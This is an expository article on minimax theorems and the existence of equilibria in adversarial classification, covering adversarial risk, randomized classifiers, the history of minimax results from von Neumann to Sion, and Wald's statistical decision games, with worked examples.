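# Minimax Theorems and the Existence of Equilibria in Adversarial Classification

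## The classification game and the order of play

Adversarial classification is the branch of machine learning that deals with inputs an opponent may have altered. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. Small changes to the input, often too small for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate classifier give the wrong label. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. The defender chooses the classifier, and the attacker alters the inputs. Many researchers treat this contest as a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

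In such a game it can matter who moves first, because the attacker can tailor the attack to a classifier that has been revealed, and the defender can tailor the classifier to a revealed attack. A minimax theorem gives conditions under which both orders of play lead to the same result. John von Neumann proved the first one in 1928. An equilibrium is a pair of choices, one per player, that neither player would want to change alone. Whether the classification game has an equilibrium depends a good deal on which classifiers the defender may use and whether they may assign some labels at random.

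### Adversarial risk

Write x for an input, y for its correct label and P for the probability distribution that labelled inputs come from. The 0-1 loss of a classifier f on the pair (x, y) is 1 if f gives x the wrong label and 0 if it gives the right one. The average of this loss over P is the risk of f, which is just its error rate. An attacker with perturbation budget ε may replace x by any point x′ at a distance of at most ε, but may not change the label. The adversarial risk is the error rate when the attacker makes the most damaging permitted replacement every time:

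$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Here d is the distance, ℓ is the loss and E is the average over the data. The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that the loss does not exceed for any permitted x′, and it equals the maximum whenever a maximum exists. The permitted points x′ make up the ε-ball around x. For very irregular classifiers the average may not be well defined, a technical problem that mathematicians later fixed.

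The distance stands in for how noticeable a change is to people. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) assumes that an attack goes undetected if the change is small enough, but acknowledges that human perception is hard to formalize. One common choice for images is to limit the change to each colour value separately. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) used this limit with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, so no colour value could change by more than about 3% of its range.

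Under this definition, an input keeps its original label even if the attacker moves it to where inputs of another class normally lie, so some error may be unavoidable. Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the adversarial risk can be zero only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart. If they are closer, the attacker can move points of different classes to the same spot, and no classifier can be right about both.

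Meunier and colleagues give a small example in which the inputs are points on a line. Half of the data sit at 0 and are negative, a quarter sit at −1 and are positive, and a quarter sit at 1 and are positive. The budget is 1. Classifier f₁ labels points to the left of −1/2 positive and all others negative. Classifier f₂ is its mirror image and labels only points to the right of 1/2 positive. Each classifier mislabels one of the two positive groups, so each has a risk of 1/4, but each has an adversarial risk of 1. Against f₁, the attacker moves the negative points from 0 to −1 and the positive points from −1 to 0, so f₁ mislabels both groups. It already mislabels the positive points at 1 without an attack.

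### The attacker as a choice of distribution

The formula for adversarial risk describes an attacker who already knows f. An attacker who moves first does not know f, so the attack must be defined without it. Usually, the attacker replaces the data distribution P with a perturbed distribution Q, which is any distribution obtained from P by moving probability mass a distance of at most ε without changing the labels.

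The set of distributions the attacker can choose from is also called an ∞-Wasserstein ball. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is, roughly, the smallest δ such that the first can be rearranged into the second without moving any mass further than δ. A ball in another Wasserstein distance would limit an average of the moves instead, so an attacker could move a few points a long way by leaving the rest in place. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) describes the same attacker using a penalty on each move, which is zero up to distance ε and infinite for longer moves or changes of label.

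Against a fixed classifier, choosing a distribution gives the attacker exactly the same power as moving the points one at a time:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

To see why, suppose the attacker moves every point to the worst place in its ε-ball. The moved points form a perturbed distribution, so the best Q does at least this much damage. Conversely, each bit of mass in any perturbed distribution lies in the ε-ball around the point it came from, so it cannot cause more loss than the worst point in that ball. Averaging over all the mass shows that no Q can cause more loss than the adversarial risk. Meunier and colleagues and Pydi and Jog turned this argument into theorems under mild conditions on the loss, and most of their work went into the technicalities.

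The attacker does gain one new option, because a perturbed distribution can split the mass at a single point, sending half of it to the left and half to the right. Splitting helps only when the attacker has not seen the classifier, since against a known classifier the attacker can send all the mass to wherever that classifier does worst. In the example, an attacker who sends half of the negative points to −1 and the other half to 1 will fool either classifier, f₁ or f₂, on one of the halves.

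### Who commits first

Let r(f, Q) be the error rate of classifier f on data from Q. If the defender commits first, the result is the min-max value, and if the attacker commits first, it is the max-min value:

$$\text{min-max}=\inf_f\,\sup_Q\, r(f,Q)\qquad\qquad \text{max-min}=\sup_Q\,\inf_f\, r(f,Q)$$

The counterpart of the supremum is the infimum, inf, which is the largest number that no choice goes below. Min-max is the lowest adversarial risk the defender can secure. It fits the usual security situation, in which a company releases a classifier and attackers then study it. In max-min, the attacker first chooses how to distort the data, and the defender then picks the best classifier for the distorted data.

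Max-min can never exceed min-max. The proof takes two lines. For every classifier f and every perturbed distribution Q,

$$\inf_{f'} r(f',Q)\ \le\ r(f,Q)\ \le\ \sup_{Q'} r(f,Q').$$

The left end does not depend on f and the right end does not depend on Q, so the inequality still holds when we take the supremum over Q on the left and the infimum over f on the right.

The proof uses no property of classifiers, so the inequality holds for any function of two variables. *Minimax theorems*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Michigan, interprets the inequality to mean that going second is never a disadvantage, because the second player can adapt to what the first has done. The difference between min-max and max-min, called the duality gap, measures how much the order of play matters. If the gap is zero, the two expressions are equal, and their common value is the value of the game.

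Even when the gap is positive, the inequality limits how good a defence can be, because any single Q gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every classifier. In the example, suppose the attacker moves all the positive points to 0, where the negative points already are. Half the data at 0 are then positive and half are negative, so whatever label a classifier gives that point, it is wrong half of the time. Every classifier therefore has an adversarial risk of at least 1/2.

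### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the standard example of a game in which the order of play matters. Players A and B each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, A pays B one unit, and if they differ, B pays A one unit. The table gives the amount A pays B, which A wants to minimize and B wants to maximize.

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | +1 | −1 |
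| **A shows tails** | −1 | +1 |

If A has to show a coin first, B matches it and A pays 1, so the min-max value is 1. If B shows first, A shows the opposite side and the payment is −1, so the max-min value is −1. The duality gap is 2, the largest possible with these payoffs.

Each player can instead choose a probability of showing heads. Choosing a side is a pure strategy, and choosing a probability is a mixed strategy. If A shows heads with probability p and B with probability q, the expected payment is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). A can make this zero whatever B does by setting p to 1/2, so min-max is at most 0. B can do the same by setting q to 1/2, so max-min is at least 0. Max-min cannot exceed min-max, so both are 0 and the gap between them is gone.

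Randomizing helps A only because B, who moves second, learns A's probabilities but not the result of the coin flip. If B could see the result before choosing, A would lose 1 every time.

When both players flip fair coins, neither can do better by changing alone. In general, a pair (f*, Q*) is a Nash equilibrium, or saddle point, of the classification game if

$$r(f^*,Q)\ \le\ r(f^*,Q^*)\ \le\ r(f,Q^*)\qquad\text{for all } f \text{ and } Q.$$

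The left inequality means that the attacker cannot raise the error by switching from Q*, and the right one means that the defender cannot lower it by switching from f*. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, since in each cell of the table one player would do better by showing the other side of the coin, but it has exactly one in mixed strategies. For classification, Pydi and Jog call an equilibrium pure when f* is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same label to the same input, and mixed when the defender randomizes. They count a perturbed distribution as a single, pure choice by the attacker, even though it may split the mass at a point.

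### Randomized classifiers

Under the definition that Pinot and colleagues use, a randomized classifier assigns each input a probability distribution over labels and draws a label from it. Its loss on an input is the probability of drawing a wrong label. A deterministic classifier is the special case in which each input has one label with probability 1. A neural network that always reports the label with the highest score is deterministic, even if its scores add up to 1.

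In practice the randomness can come from several places. The defender can train a few networks and pick one at random for each input, or add noise to the weights of a single network, or add noise to the input. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, describe all of these as drawing a deterministic classifier f from a base class, the set of classifiers that the defender may choose from or mix over. If μ stands for the probabilities of the draw, the adversarial risk becomes

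$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu}\big[\ell(f(x'),y)\big]\Big]$$

The supremum is outside the average over draws because the attacker, who knows every classifier in the mixture and its probability, must choose one x′ before the draw. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) likewise makes the draw independent of the input, so no attacker can tamper with the draw. If the supremum were inside the average, the attacker would see the draw before choosing x′, and the mixture's adversarial risk would be the average of its members' adversarial risks. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the mixture's actual adversarial risk never exceeds this average.

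The adversarial risk can be much lower when the defender randomizes. Suppose the defender in the example flips a fair coin between f₁ and f₂. The attacker can still move every positive point to 0, where both classifiers output "negative". Moving a negative point to −1 causes an error only in f₁, moving it to 1 causes an error only in f₂, and no reachable point causes an error in both. The attack therefore succeeds half of the time on negative points and every time on positive points. Each class makes up half of the data, so the adversarial risk is 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1 = 3/4, compared with 1 for each classifier alone.

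Randomizing can help only the player who moves first. A defender who already knows Q can do at least as well by using the classifier in the mixture with the lowest error on Q, since the mixture's error is an average of its classifiers' errors and an average is never smaller than its smallest term. The max-min value is therefore the same whether or not the defender may randomize.

This definition is limited because it counts only the expected error on a single attempt. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention other work in which the attacker may try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. A classifier that errs with probability 1/2 on each independent attempt will err at least once in ten attempts with probability above 99.9%. Whether 3/4 is better than 1 then depends on what the attacker loses when an attack fails.

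### Equality, attainment and the classifiers allowed

The slides for *Lecture 9* of a convex optimization course on MIT OpenCourseWare state that a saddle point exists if and only if min-max equals max-min and each player has a strategy that attains the common value. Equal values alone do not guarantee an equilibrium. If (f*, Q*) is a saddle point, a defender who announces f* suffers at most r(f*, Q*), and an attacker who announces Q* secures at least that much. Min-max is therefore at most r(f*, Q*) and max-min is at least r(f*, Q*), so all three are equal by the max-min inequality. Conversely, if the two values are equal and f* and Q* attain them, r(f*, Q*) equals the common value, and neither player can improve on it.

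There may be no optimal classifier even when the min-max and max-min values are equal. Suppose a defender has classifiers with adversarial risks of 0.11, 0.101, 0.1001 and so on, but none with a risk of exactly 0.1. The infimum is 0.1 and may equal the max-min value, but no classifier achieves it, so there is no equilibrium. In the setting of Meunier and colleagues, the attacker always has an optimal strategy but the defender may not, so they also work with approximate equilibria, in which the defender comes within some small δ of the game's value. That is good enough for most practical purposes, but proving that an approximate equilibrium exists is a weaker result than proving that an optimal classifier exists.

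The set of classifiers open to the defender affects both the values and the gap. For the example, the numbers come out as follows.

| Classifiers allowed | Defender commits first | Attacker commits first |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ or f₂, no randomizing | 1 | 3/4 |
| Any mixture of f₁ and f₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Every deterministic classifier | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The 3/4 in the right-hand column comes from an attacker who moves all positive points to 0 and splits the negative ones evenly between −1 and 1. For the last row, a classifier that labels every point positive is enough. Its error is 1/2 because it misclassifies the negative half of the data whatever the attacker does, and no classifier can guarantee a lower error. Choosing between f₁ and f₂ by coin flip therefore helps a defender limited to those two, but is unnecessary if the defender can use any classifier.

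Enlarging the set of classifiers can lower the minimum adversarial risk but cannot raise it. García Trillos and García Trillos therefore allow all measurable classifiers, which excludes only pathological rules, to obtain a lower bound on the risk for neural networks or any other restricted family. They also allow a distribution over labels at each input, so the bound covers randomized classifiers. The bound may be well below the risk that a particular family of networks can achieve.

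By 2023, published results seemed to conflict on whether randomizing helps, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues trace much of the conflict to the set of classifiers considered. The theorems in which deterministic classifiers suffice mostly concern very large sets, such as all measurable classifiers. They do not directly apply to the sets people use in practice, such as linear classifiers or networks with a fixed number of layers.

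## Minimax theorems from von Neumann to Sion, 1928 to 1958

In *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games", 1928), von Neumann proved that every zero-sum game in which both players have finitely many choices, such as matching pennies, has a value if the players may randomize. The French mathematician Émile Borel had posed the problem. Borel also presented von Neumann's first announcement of the result to the Academy of Sciences in Paris, as Ben-El-Mechaiekh and Dimand (2010) recount in *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem*.

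A defender choosing a classifier, or an attacker shifting a point, usually has infinitely many options. Von Neumann's theorem does not cover such games directly, and over the next thirty years mathematicians worked out what conditions must replace finiteness. Below, x is the minimizing player's choice and y is the maximizing player's choice, rather than an input and its label, and K(x, y) is the minimizer's loss.

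### Finite games

Suppose the minimizer has m pure strategies and the maximizer has n. Let a_ij be the payment when the minimizer plays i and the maximizer plays j. If the minimizer mixes with probabilities p and the maximizer with probabilities q, the expected payment is the sum of p_i a_ij q_j over all pairs. Von Neumann proved that

$$\min_p\,\max_q\ \sum_{i,j}p_i\,a_{ij}\,q_j\;=\;\max_q\,\min_p\ \sum_{i,j}p_i\,a_{ij}\,q_j .$$

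The formula uses min and max instead of the inf and sup in the general definitions because both players have optimal mixed strategies in a finite game. The theorem therefore gives both equality and attainment. In *Game Theory, Alive*, Karlin and Peres (2015) describe the value as an average gain that one player can guarantee and an average loss that the other can guarantee not to exceed, even if each knows the other's strategy.

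The shortest proof today uses linear programming, the study of how to maximize or minimize a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Von Neumann's 1928 proof did not use it, because linear programming took shape only in the 1940s.

Once the minimizer has announced p, the maximizer moves second and so gains nothing by mixing. The minimizer is therefore looking for the smallest number v for which some p satisfies

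$$\sum_i p_i\,a_{ij}\le v\quad\text{for every } j.$$

By the same reasoning, a maximizer who commits first is looking for the largest number w for which some q satisfies

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,q_j\ge w\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The smallest v is the min-max value and the largest w is the max-min value. We have to show that they are equal.

We may assume that every payment is positive, because adding the same constant to all of them raises both values by that constant and leaves the optimal strategies unchanged. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* uses this adjustment to solve a game with two strategies on each side. In matching pennies, adding 2 turns the payments of 1 and −1 into 3 and 1.

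With v and w positive, we can divide by them. Write u_i for p_i/v and z_j for q_j/w. The probabilities add up to 1, so the u_i add up to 1/v and the z_j to 1/w. Making v small is the same as making the sum of the u_i large, and making w large is the same as making the sum of the z_j small. The two players' problems become

$$\text{maximize }\sum_i u_i\ \text{ subject to }\ \sum_i u_i\,a_{ij}\le 1\ \text{ for every } j,\quad u_i\ge 0,$$

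$$\text{minimize }\sum_j z_j\ \text{ subject to }\ \sum_j a_{ij}\,z_j\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i,\quad z_j\ge 0.$$

In the language of linear programming these two problems are duals. For any u and z that satisfy the constraints,

$$\sum_i u_i\ \le\ \sum_i u_i\sum_j a_{ij}z_j\ =\ \sum_j z_j\sum_i u_i a_{ij}\ \le\ \sum_j z_j .$$

This is the max-min inequality in different variables. By the duality theorem of linear programming, if some u and some z satisfy the constraints, then both problems have optimal solutions and their optimal sums are equal. Setting every u_i to zero satisfies the constraints on u, and large enough z_j satisfy the constraints on z because all the payments are positive. Hence 1/v = 1/w, so v = w, and multiplying the optimal u and z by this value gives optimal probabilities p and q.

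Most of the difficulty is in proving the duality theorem, which relies on the fact that a hyperplane can separate two disjoint closed convex sets if one of them is bounded. In *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory*, Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán (2002) proved that von Neumann's theorem and this separation result imply each other, through a chain of implications that includes many of the later minimax theorems.

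The game with classifiers f₁ and f₂ illustrates the method. The attacker has only two attacks worth considering. Both move all positive points to 0, but one moves the negative points to −1 and the other moves them to 1. Classifier f₁ has an error rate of 1 under the first attack and 1/2 under the second, and the rates are reversed for f₂. The defender's constraints are therefore u₁ + u₂/2 ≤ 1 and u₁/2 + u₂ ≤ 1. The largest possible sum is 4/3, at u₁ = u₂ = 2/3, which again gives a value of 3/4 and a fair coin flip between the two classifiers.

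### Mixing over infinitely many strategies

When a player has infinitely many pure strategies, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over them, and the expected payment is a double integral:

$$K(p,q)=\iint K(x,y)\,dp(x)\,dq(y).$$

Suppose the minimizer draws x from the distribution p with probability t and from p′ otherwise. The expected payment is then t K(p, q) + (1 − t) K(p′, q), whatever the shape of K, so it is linear in p. It is linear in q for the same reason. The set of distributions is convex because a mixture of two distributions is itself a distribution. Randomizing therefore removes any difficulty caused by the shape of the payoff. Even when a neural network's loss is irregular, the expected loss is linear in the defender's distribution over networks.

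Infinite games raise other problems that linearity does not solve. The integral must exist, and its value should not depend on whether we average over x or y first. For ordinary probability distributions, both hold if the payoff is bounded and measurable. We must also check that a sequence of better and better strategies has a limit among the permitted strategies, and that the payoff is not suddenly worse at this limit.

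In ordinary space, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limit points. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes both endpoints. If it excludes 0, it is not compact, because the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approaches 0, which is not in the set. The positive integers are not compact because they are unbounded. In general spaces, a set is compact if every collection of open sets that covers it contains a finite subcollection that also covers it. Proofs use this definition to reduce an infinite game to a finite one.

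Jean Ville extended von Neumann's theorem to continuous payoffs on compact sets in 1938. The case where both players choose numbers between 0 and 1 illustrates the idea. Because the payoff is continuous on a compact set, for any δ > 0 we can lay a grid over the interval so fine that moving either player's number to the nearest grid point changes the payment by at most δ. The game restricted to the grid is finite, so it has a value v. A minimizer who plays the optimal mix for the grid pays at most v + δ against any y, and a maximizer who does the same receives at least v − δ against any x. The duality gap of the original game is therefore at most 2δ. Since δ can be as small as we like, the gap is zero.

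This argument proves that the values are equal, but not that optimal strategies exist. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that optimal strategies exist whenever the sets of pure strategies are compact and the payoff is continuous. The result also covers games with any number of players and games that are not zero-sum. In the proof, a sequence of distributions converges if the average of every continuous function converges. For example, choosing 1/n for certain converges to choosing 0 for certain. With this definition, the distributions over a compact set form a compact set, and a continuous payoff has a continuous expectation.

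Glicksberg then assigned to each pair of mixed strategies (p, q) the set of pairs whose first strategy is a best reply to q and whose second is a best reply to p. A pair that belongs to its own set is an equilibrium, because each strategy in it is a best reply to the other. Shizuo Kakutani had already proved that maps of this kind have a point that belongs to its own set in finite-dimensional spaces, and Glicksberg extended the theorem to infinite-dimensional ones, such as the space of distributions.

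### Fan's theorem and Sion's theorem

Minimax theorems can replace continuity with a weaker condition, semicontinuity. A function is lower semicontinuous if its value at each point is no higher than the lowest level it approaches nearby, so it may drop suddenly at a point but may not jump up there. A lower semicontinuous function on a compact set has a minimum. Without this condition, a minimum may not exist. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function that equals x for x above 0 and equals 1 at x = 0 gets as close to 0 as we like but never reaches it, because it jumps up at x = 0. Upper semicontinuity allows upward jumps but not downward ones, and it guarantees a maximum on a compact set. A continuous function is both lower and upper semicontinuous.

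Ky Fan's *Minimax Theorems* (1952), a report for the US National Bureau of Standards with a journal version in 1953, requires compactness and semicontinuity for one player only. Fan also did without straight lines between strategies. In place of ordinary convexity, the theorem requires that for any two strategies x₁ and x₂ and any weight t between 0 and 1 there is a strategy x₀ with

$$K(x_0,y)\ \le\ t\,K(x_1,y)+(1-t)\,K(x_2,y)\qquad\text{for every } y.$$

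Frenk and colleagues give this condition a game-theoretic reading: for every mixed strategy there is a pure one that does at least as well against everything. Fan's theorem states that if the minimizer's set is compact, K is lower semicontinuous in x, and both players satisfy this condition (with the inequality reversed for the maximizer), then

$$\min_x\,\sup_y K(x,y)=\sup_y\,\min_x K(x,y).$$

The maximizer's set can be any set. When both sets are compact, Fan's proof uses von Neumann's theorem. Fan picks finitely many strategies for each player, solves that finite game with mixed strategies, and then replaces each player's mixture with a pure strategy that does at least as well. Compactness extends the conclusion from finite selections to the full sets.

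Mixed strategies satisfy Fan's convexity condition, so for a bounded, measurable payoff it is enough that one player has a compact set of pure strategies and that the payoff has the right kind of semicontinuity in that player's choice. By Fan's theorem, that player then has an optimal mixed strategy, but the opponent may not. Similarly, in the setting of Meunier and colleagues, an optimal attack exists but an optimal classifier may not.

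Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, relaxed convexity in another way. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. It is quasi-convex if, for every number c, the points where its value is at most c form a convex set. Equivalently, its value between two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. On the real line, the square root of the distance from 0 is quasi-convex because it falls until 0 and rises afterwards, but it is not convex because its graph rises above the segment joining its lowest point to any other point. A function is quasi-concave if its negative is quasi-convex, so along any line it never falls and then rises again.

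Let X and Y be convex sets in spaces where sums, multiples and limits make sense, and let at least one of them be compact. Sion's theorem requires two things of the payoff:

- for each fixed y, K(x, y) is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in x;
- for each fixed x, K(x, y) is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in y.

Under these conditions,

$$\inf_{x\in X}\,\sup_{y\in Y}K(x,y)=\sup_{y\in Y}\,\inf_{x\in X}K(x,y).$$

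If X is compact, the minimizer has an optimal choice, and if Y is compact, the maximizer has one. If both are compact, the game has a saddle point, and neither player needs to randomize. Sion pointed out that the two kinds of convexity are independent, so neither Fan's theorem nor the one above contains the other.

According to Frenk and colleagues, quasi-convexity already appeared in von Neumann's 1928 paper, which covered continuous payoffs that are quasi-convex for one player and quasi-concave for the other. They suspect that later authors remembered only the linear case because von Neumann's 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern mentions only that case. *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (Holzman, 2023) describes the general version of 1928 slightly differently, with convex and concave payoffs.

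Sion's proof shows where each condition is used. Assume both sets are compact and suppose, for contradiction, that some number c lies strictly between the max-min and min-max values. Then for every x there is a y with K(x, y) > c, and for every y there is an x with K(x, y) < c. Semicontinuity makes the sets of points that satisfy these inequalities open, so by compactness finitely many of them cover each set. This gives a finite list A of choices for the minimizer and a finite list B for the maximizer.

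Sion removed points from both lists until every remaining point was needed. He then used a theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz about sets that cover a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterparts. This theorem gives a mixture x₀ of the points in A with K(x₀, y) > c for every y in B, and a mixture y₀ of the points in B with K(x, y₀) < c for every x in A. Quasi-convexity extends the inequality K(x, y₀) < c from the points of A to all their mixtures, including x₀. Quasi-concavity likewise extends K(x₀, y) > c from the points of B to all their mixtures, including y₀. So K(x₀, y₀) is both below and above c, which is impossible. When only one set is compact, a short extra step reduces the problem to this case.

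### Dropping convexity

Suppose the minimizer chooses x and the maximizer chooses y, both between 0 and 1, and the payoff is (x − y)². Both strategy sets are convex and compact. The payoff is continuous, and it is convex in x, which satisfies the theorem's condition for the minimizer. But the theorem also requires the payoff to be quasi-concave in y, and this one is convex in y instead. When x = 1/2, for example, the payoff is lowest at y = 1/2 and highest at y = 0 and y = 1.

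If the minimizer commits first, the maximizer picks whichever end is farther from x, so the payment is the larger of x² and (1 − x)². The minimizer's best choice is x = 1/2, so the min-max value is 1/4. If the maximizer commits first, the minimizer picks the same number and pays nothing, so the max-min value is 0.

Now let the maximizer choose 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip. The expected payment is

$$\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12(1-x)^2=\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2+\tfrac14,$$

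which is at least 1/4 for every x. The max-min value rises to 1/4 and the gap closes. The minimizer still plays x = 1/2 without randomizing.

This one-sidedness is general. Suppose the payoff K(x, y) is convex in x, and the minimizer considers drawing x at random from a distribution with mean x̄. By convexity, K(x̄, y) is no larger than the average of K(x, y) over the draw, for every y, so playing x̄ is at least as good as randomizing. A minimizer whose payoff is convex in their own choice, or a maximizer whose payoff is concave in theirs, therefore has no need to randomize, even if the opponent does.

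Quasi-convexity is too weak for this conclusion, because an average of quasi-convex functions can fail to be quasi-convex. If the payoff is the square root of the distance instead of its square, it is still quasi-convex in x for each y. But against an even mix of y = 0 and y = 1, the expected payment is 1/2 at x = 0 and x = 1 and about 0.71 at x = 1/2, so it is not quasi-convex in x. If the minimizer must choose a single number, the lowest payment it can guarantee is about 0.71, at x = 1/2. If it instead draws 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the expected payment stays below 0.64 whatever the maximizer does.

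### Dropping compactness

In 1945 Abraham Wald gave an example of a game that has no value even with mixed strategies. Two players each name a positive integer, and the larger integer wins. Holzman analyses a version in which the maximizer receives 1 for a win or a tie and 0 for a loss.

Suppose the minimizer commits to a probability distribution over the integers. For any positive probability, however small, there is an integer N that the minimizer exceeds with less than that probability. The maximizer can answer with N and almost always win, so the min-max value is 1. If the maximizer commits first, the minimizer can do the same, so the max-min value is 0. The gap between the two values is as large as the payoffs permit, so mixing has not reduced it.

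The expected payoff is linear in both mixtures, and the payoff is continuous because the integers have no limit points. The game lacks only compactness, since mixed strategies can put their probability on ever larger numbers without converging to any distribution. Compactness on one side would be enough to give the game a value. For example, a maximizer who may also name infinity always wins, so both values are 1. If the maximizer may name only numbers up to 1,000, the minimizer names 1,001 and both values are 0. Wald proved the general form of this last case, that a game with a bounded payoff has a value in mixed strategies whenever one player has finitely many pure strategies.

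Holzman considered games that always end with one winner and one loser, with any number of strategies for each player. Restricting the players to some of their strategies gives a smaller game, called a restriction. Holzman proved that min-max equals max-min in such a game and in all its restrictions if and only if no restriction is a copy of "the larger integer wins". A game that contains a copy can still have a value because of strategies outside the copy. The theorem does not guarantee that either player has an optimal strategy.

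One proposed remedy is to let players use finitely additive probabilities. Under an ordinary distribution, the probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 1, but a finitely additive probability can assign 0 to each integer and still assign 1 to the set of all integers. A player who uses such a probability in effect picks a number larger than any fixed integer. But Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva (2017), in *Zero-sum games with charges*, explain that two such strategies may not determine a unique expected payoff.

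In Wald's game, the order of integration determines who wins. If we average over x first, x exceeds every fixed y with probability 1 and the minimizer wins. If we average over y first, the maximizer wins. *Solution of Wald's Game Using Loadings and Allowed Strategies* (2011) recalls an earlier result that the game has a value once the order of integration is fixed, and that the order favours the player whose choice is averaged first. That player in effect has the advantage of moving second.

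### Dropping semicontinuity

Sion's paper includes a game that violates only one of the conditions. The minimizer chooses x and the maximizer chooses y, both between 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 if x = 0 and y < 1/2, or if x = 1 and y ≥ 1/2, and it is 1 otherwise. This payoff is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in x and quasi-concave in y. It is not upper semicontinuous in y, because when x = 1 it drops from 1 to 0 as y reaches 1/2. The minimizer can always hold the payoff to 0 by moving second, but the maximizer can always make it 1 if the minimizer moves first.

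Mixing repairs this game. It is matching pennies in disguise, and with a fair coin flip on each side both values become 1/2. A game that Sion published with Philip Wolfe in 1957 is worse, because no amount of mixing helps. Both players again choose numbers between 0 and 1, and the payment is

$$K(x,y)=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if } x<y\ \text{ or }\ x>y+\tfrac12,\\[2pt] 0&\text{if } x=y\ \text{ or }\ x=y+\tfrac12,\\[2pt] -1&\text{if } y<x<y+\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

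The minimizer wins by naming the larger number, but only if the margin is less than 1/2. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, note that the game also describes a contest in which two commanders divide their forces between two battlefields and one has a head start.

The most a maximizer who commits first can guarantee is an expected payment of 1/3, by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. The lowest expected payment a minimizer who commits first can guarantee is 3/7, by choosing 1/4 with probability 1/7, 1/2 with probability 2/7 and 1 with probability 4/7. Against y = 0, for example, the expected payment under this mix is −1/7 + 0 + 4/7 = 3/7. The duality gap is 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21, or about 0.095. Each player has an optimal strategy for moving first, so attainment holds even though equality fails.

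The interval from 0 to 1 is compact, and so is the set of distributions over it. The problem is that the payoff jumps at 1/2. Against x = 1, the maximizer receives 1 for every y below 1/2 but 0 at y = 1/2. Against y = 0, the minimizer receives 1 for every positive x below 1/2 but 0 at x = 1/2. Both players want to be as close to 1/2 as possible without reaching it, and whoever moves second can always go a little closer. Aspect and Ewerhart explain the gap by this competition.

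By Fan's theorem, semicontinuity on one side would be enough to give the game a value. Changing the payment on both ties from 0 to +1 makes the payoff upper semicontinuous, and changing it to −1 makes it lower semicontinuous. Either change closes the gap. Moving the winning margin away from 1/2 also closes it. Aspect and Ewerhart calculated a value of 1/3 for any margin between 1/2 and 1, and 1/2 for any margin between 1/3 and 1/2. The gap exists only when the margin is exactly 1/2.

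In that case, the game lacks even approximate equilibria at some levels of precision. Aspect and Ewerhart cite a 1977 theorem by Stef Tijs that a zero-sum game has a value if and only if it has approximate equilibria of every precision.

A computer calculation on a grid would not reveal the problem either. Each grid version is a finite game and has a value by von Neumann's theorem, but Ville's argument no longer applies, because no grid is fine enough near a jump. For any even number of steps from four upwards, Aspect and Ewerhart found a value of 2/5, which lies between the two true values. An odd number of steps gives 3/7 if the payoff formula stays the same, and 1/2, more than either true value, if the winning margin is rounded down to the nearest grid point.

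## Statistical tests and spam filters as games, 1939 to 2016

The statistician Abraham Wald, who devised the integer game without a value, used two-player games to unify statistics. According to the University of St Andrews history of mathematics website, his 1939 paper introduced a decision framework that covered both estimating a quantity and testing a hypothesis. A test between two hypotheses is a classifier with two labels, so many questions about adversarial classification first came up in statistics.

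### Statistics as a game against nature

In Wald's game, nature chooses the true state of the world, such as the distribution the data come from. The statistician chooses a decision rule, which assigns a decision to every possible set of data. The statistician's expected loss is nature's gain. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Statistical game* describes nature's mixed strategies as probability distributions over states, known as priors, and the statistician's as randomized decision rules. Although nature has no aims, treating it as an opponent is a way to look for the rule with the lowest worst-case loss, called the minimax rule.

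Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and a statistician has to decide which after one toss. Tails proves the coin is fair. After heads, the statistician answers "two-headed" with probability h. The probability of error is then h/2 if the coin is fair and 1 − h if it is two-headed. The statistician minimizes the larger of these by making them equal, at h = 2/3, where both are 1/3.

Nature can guarantee the same 1/3 by making the coin fair with probability 2/3. The coin is then fair and lands heads with probability 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, and it is two-headed with probability 1/3, so either answer to heads is wrong with probability 1/3 overall. This prior is the least favourable distribution, the one under which the best rule has the highest probability of error.

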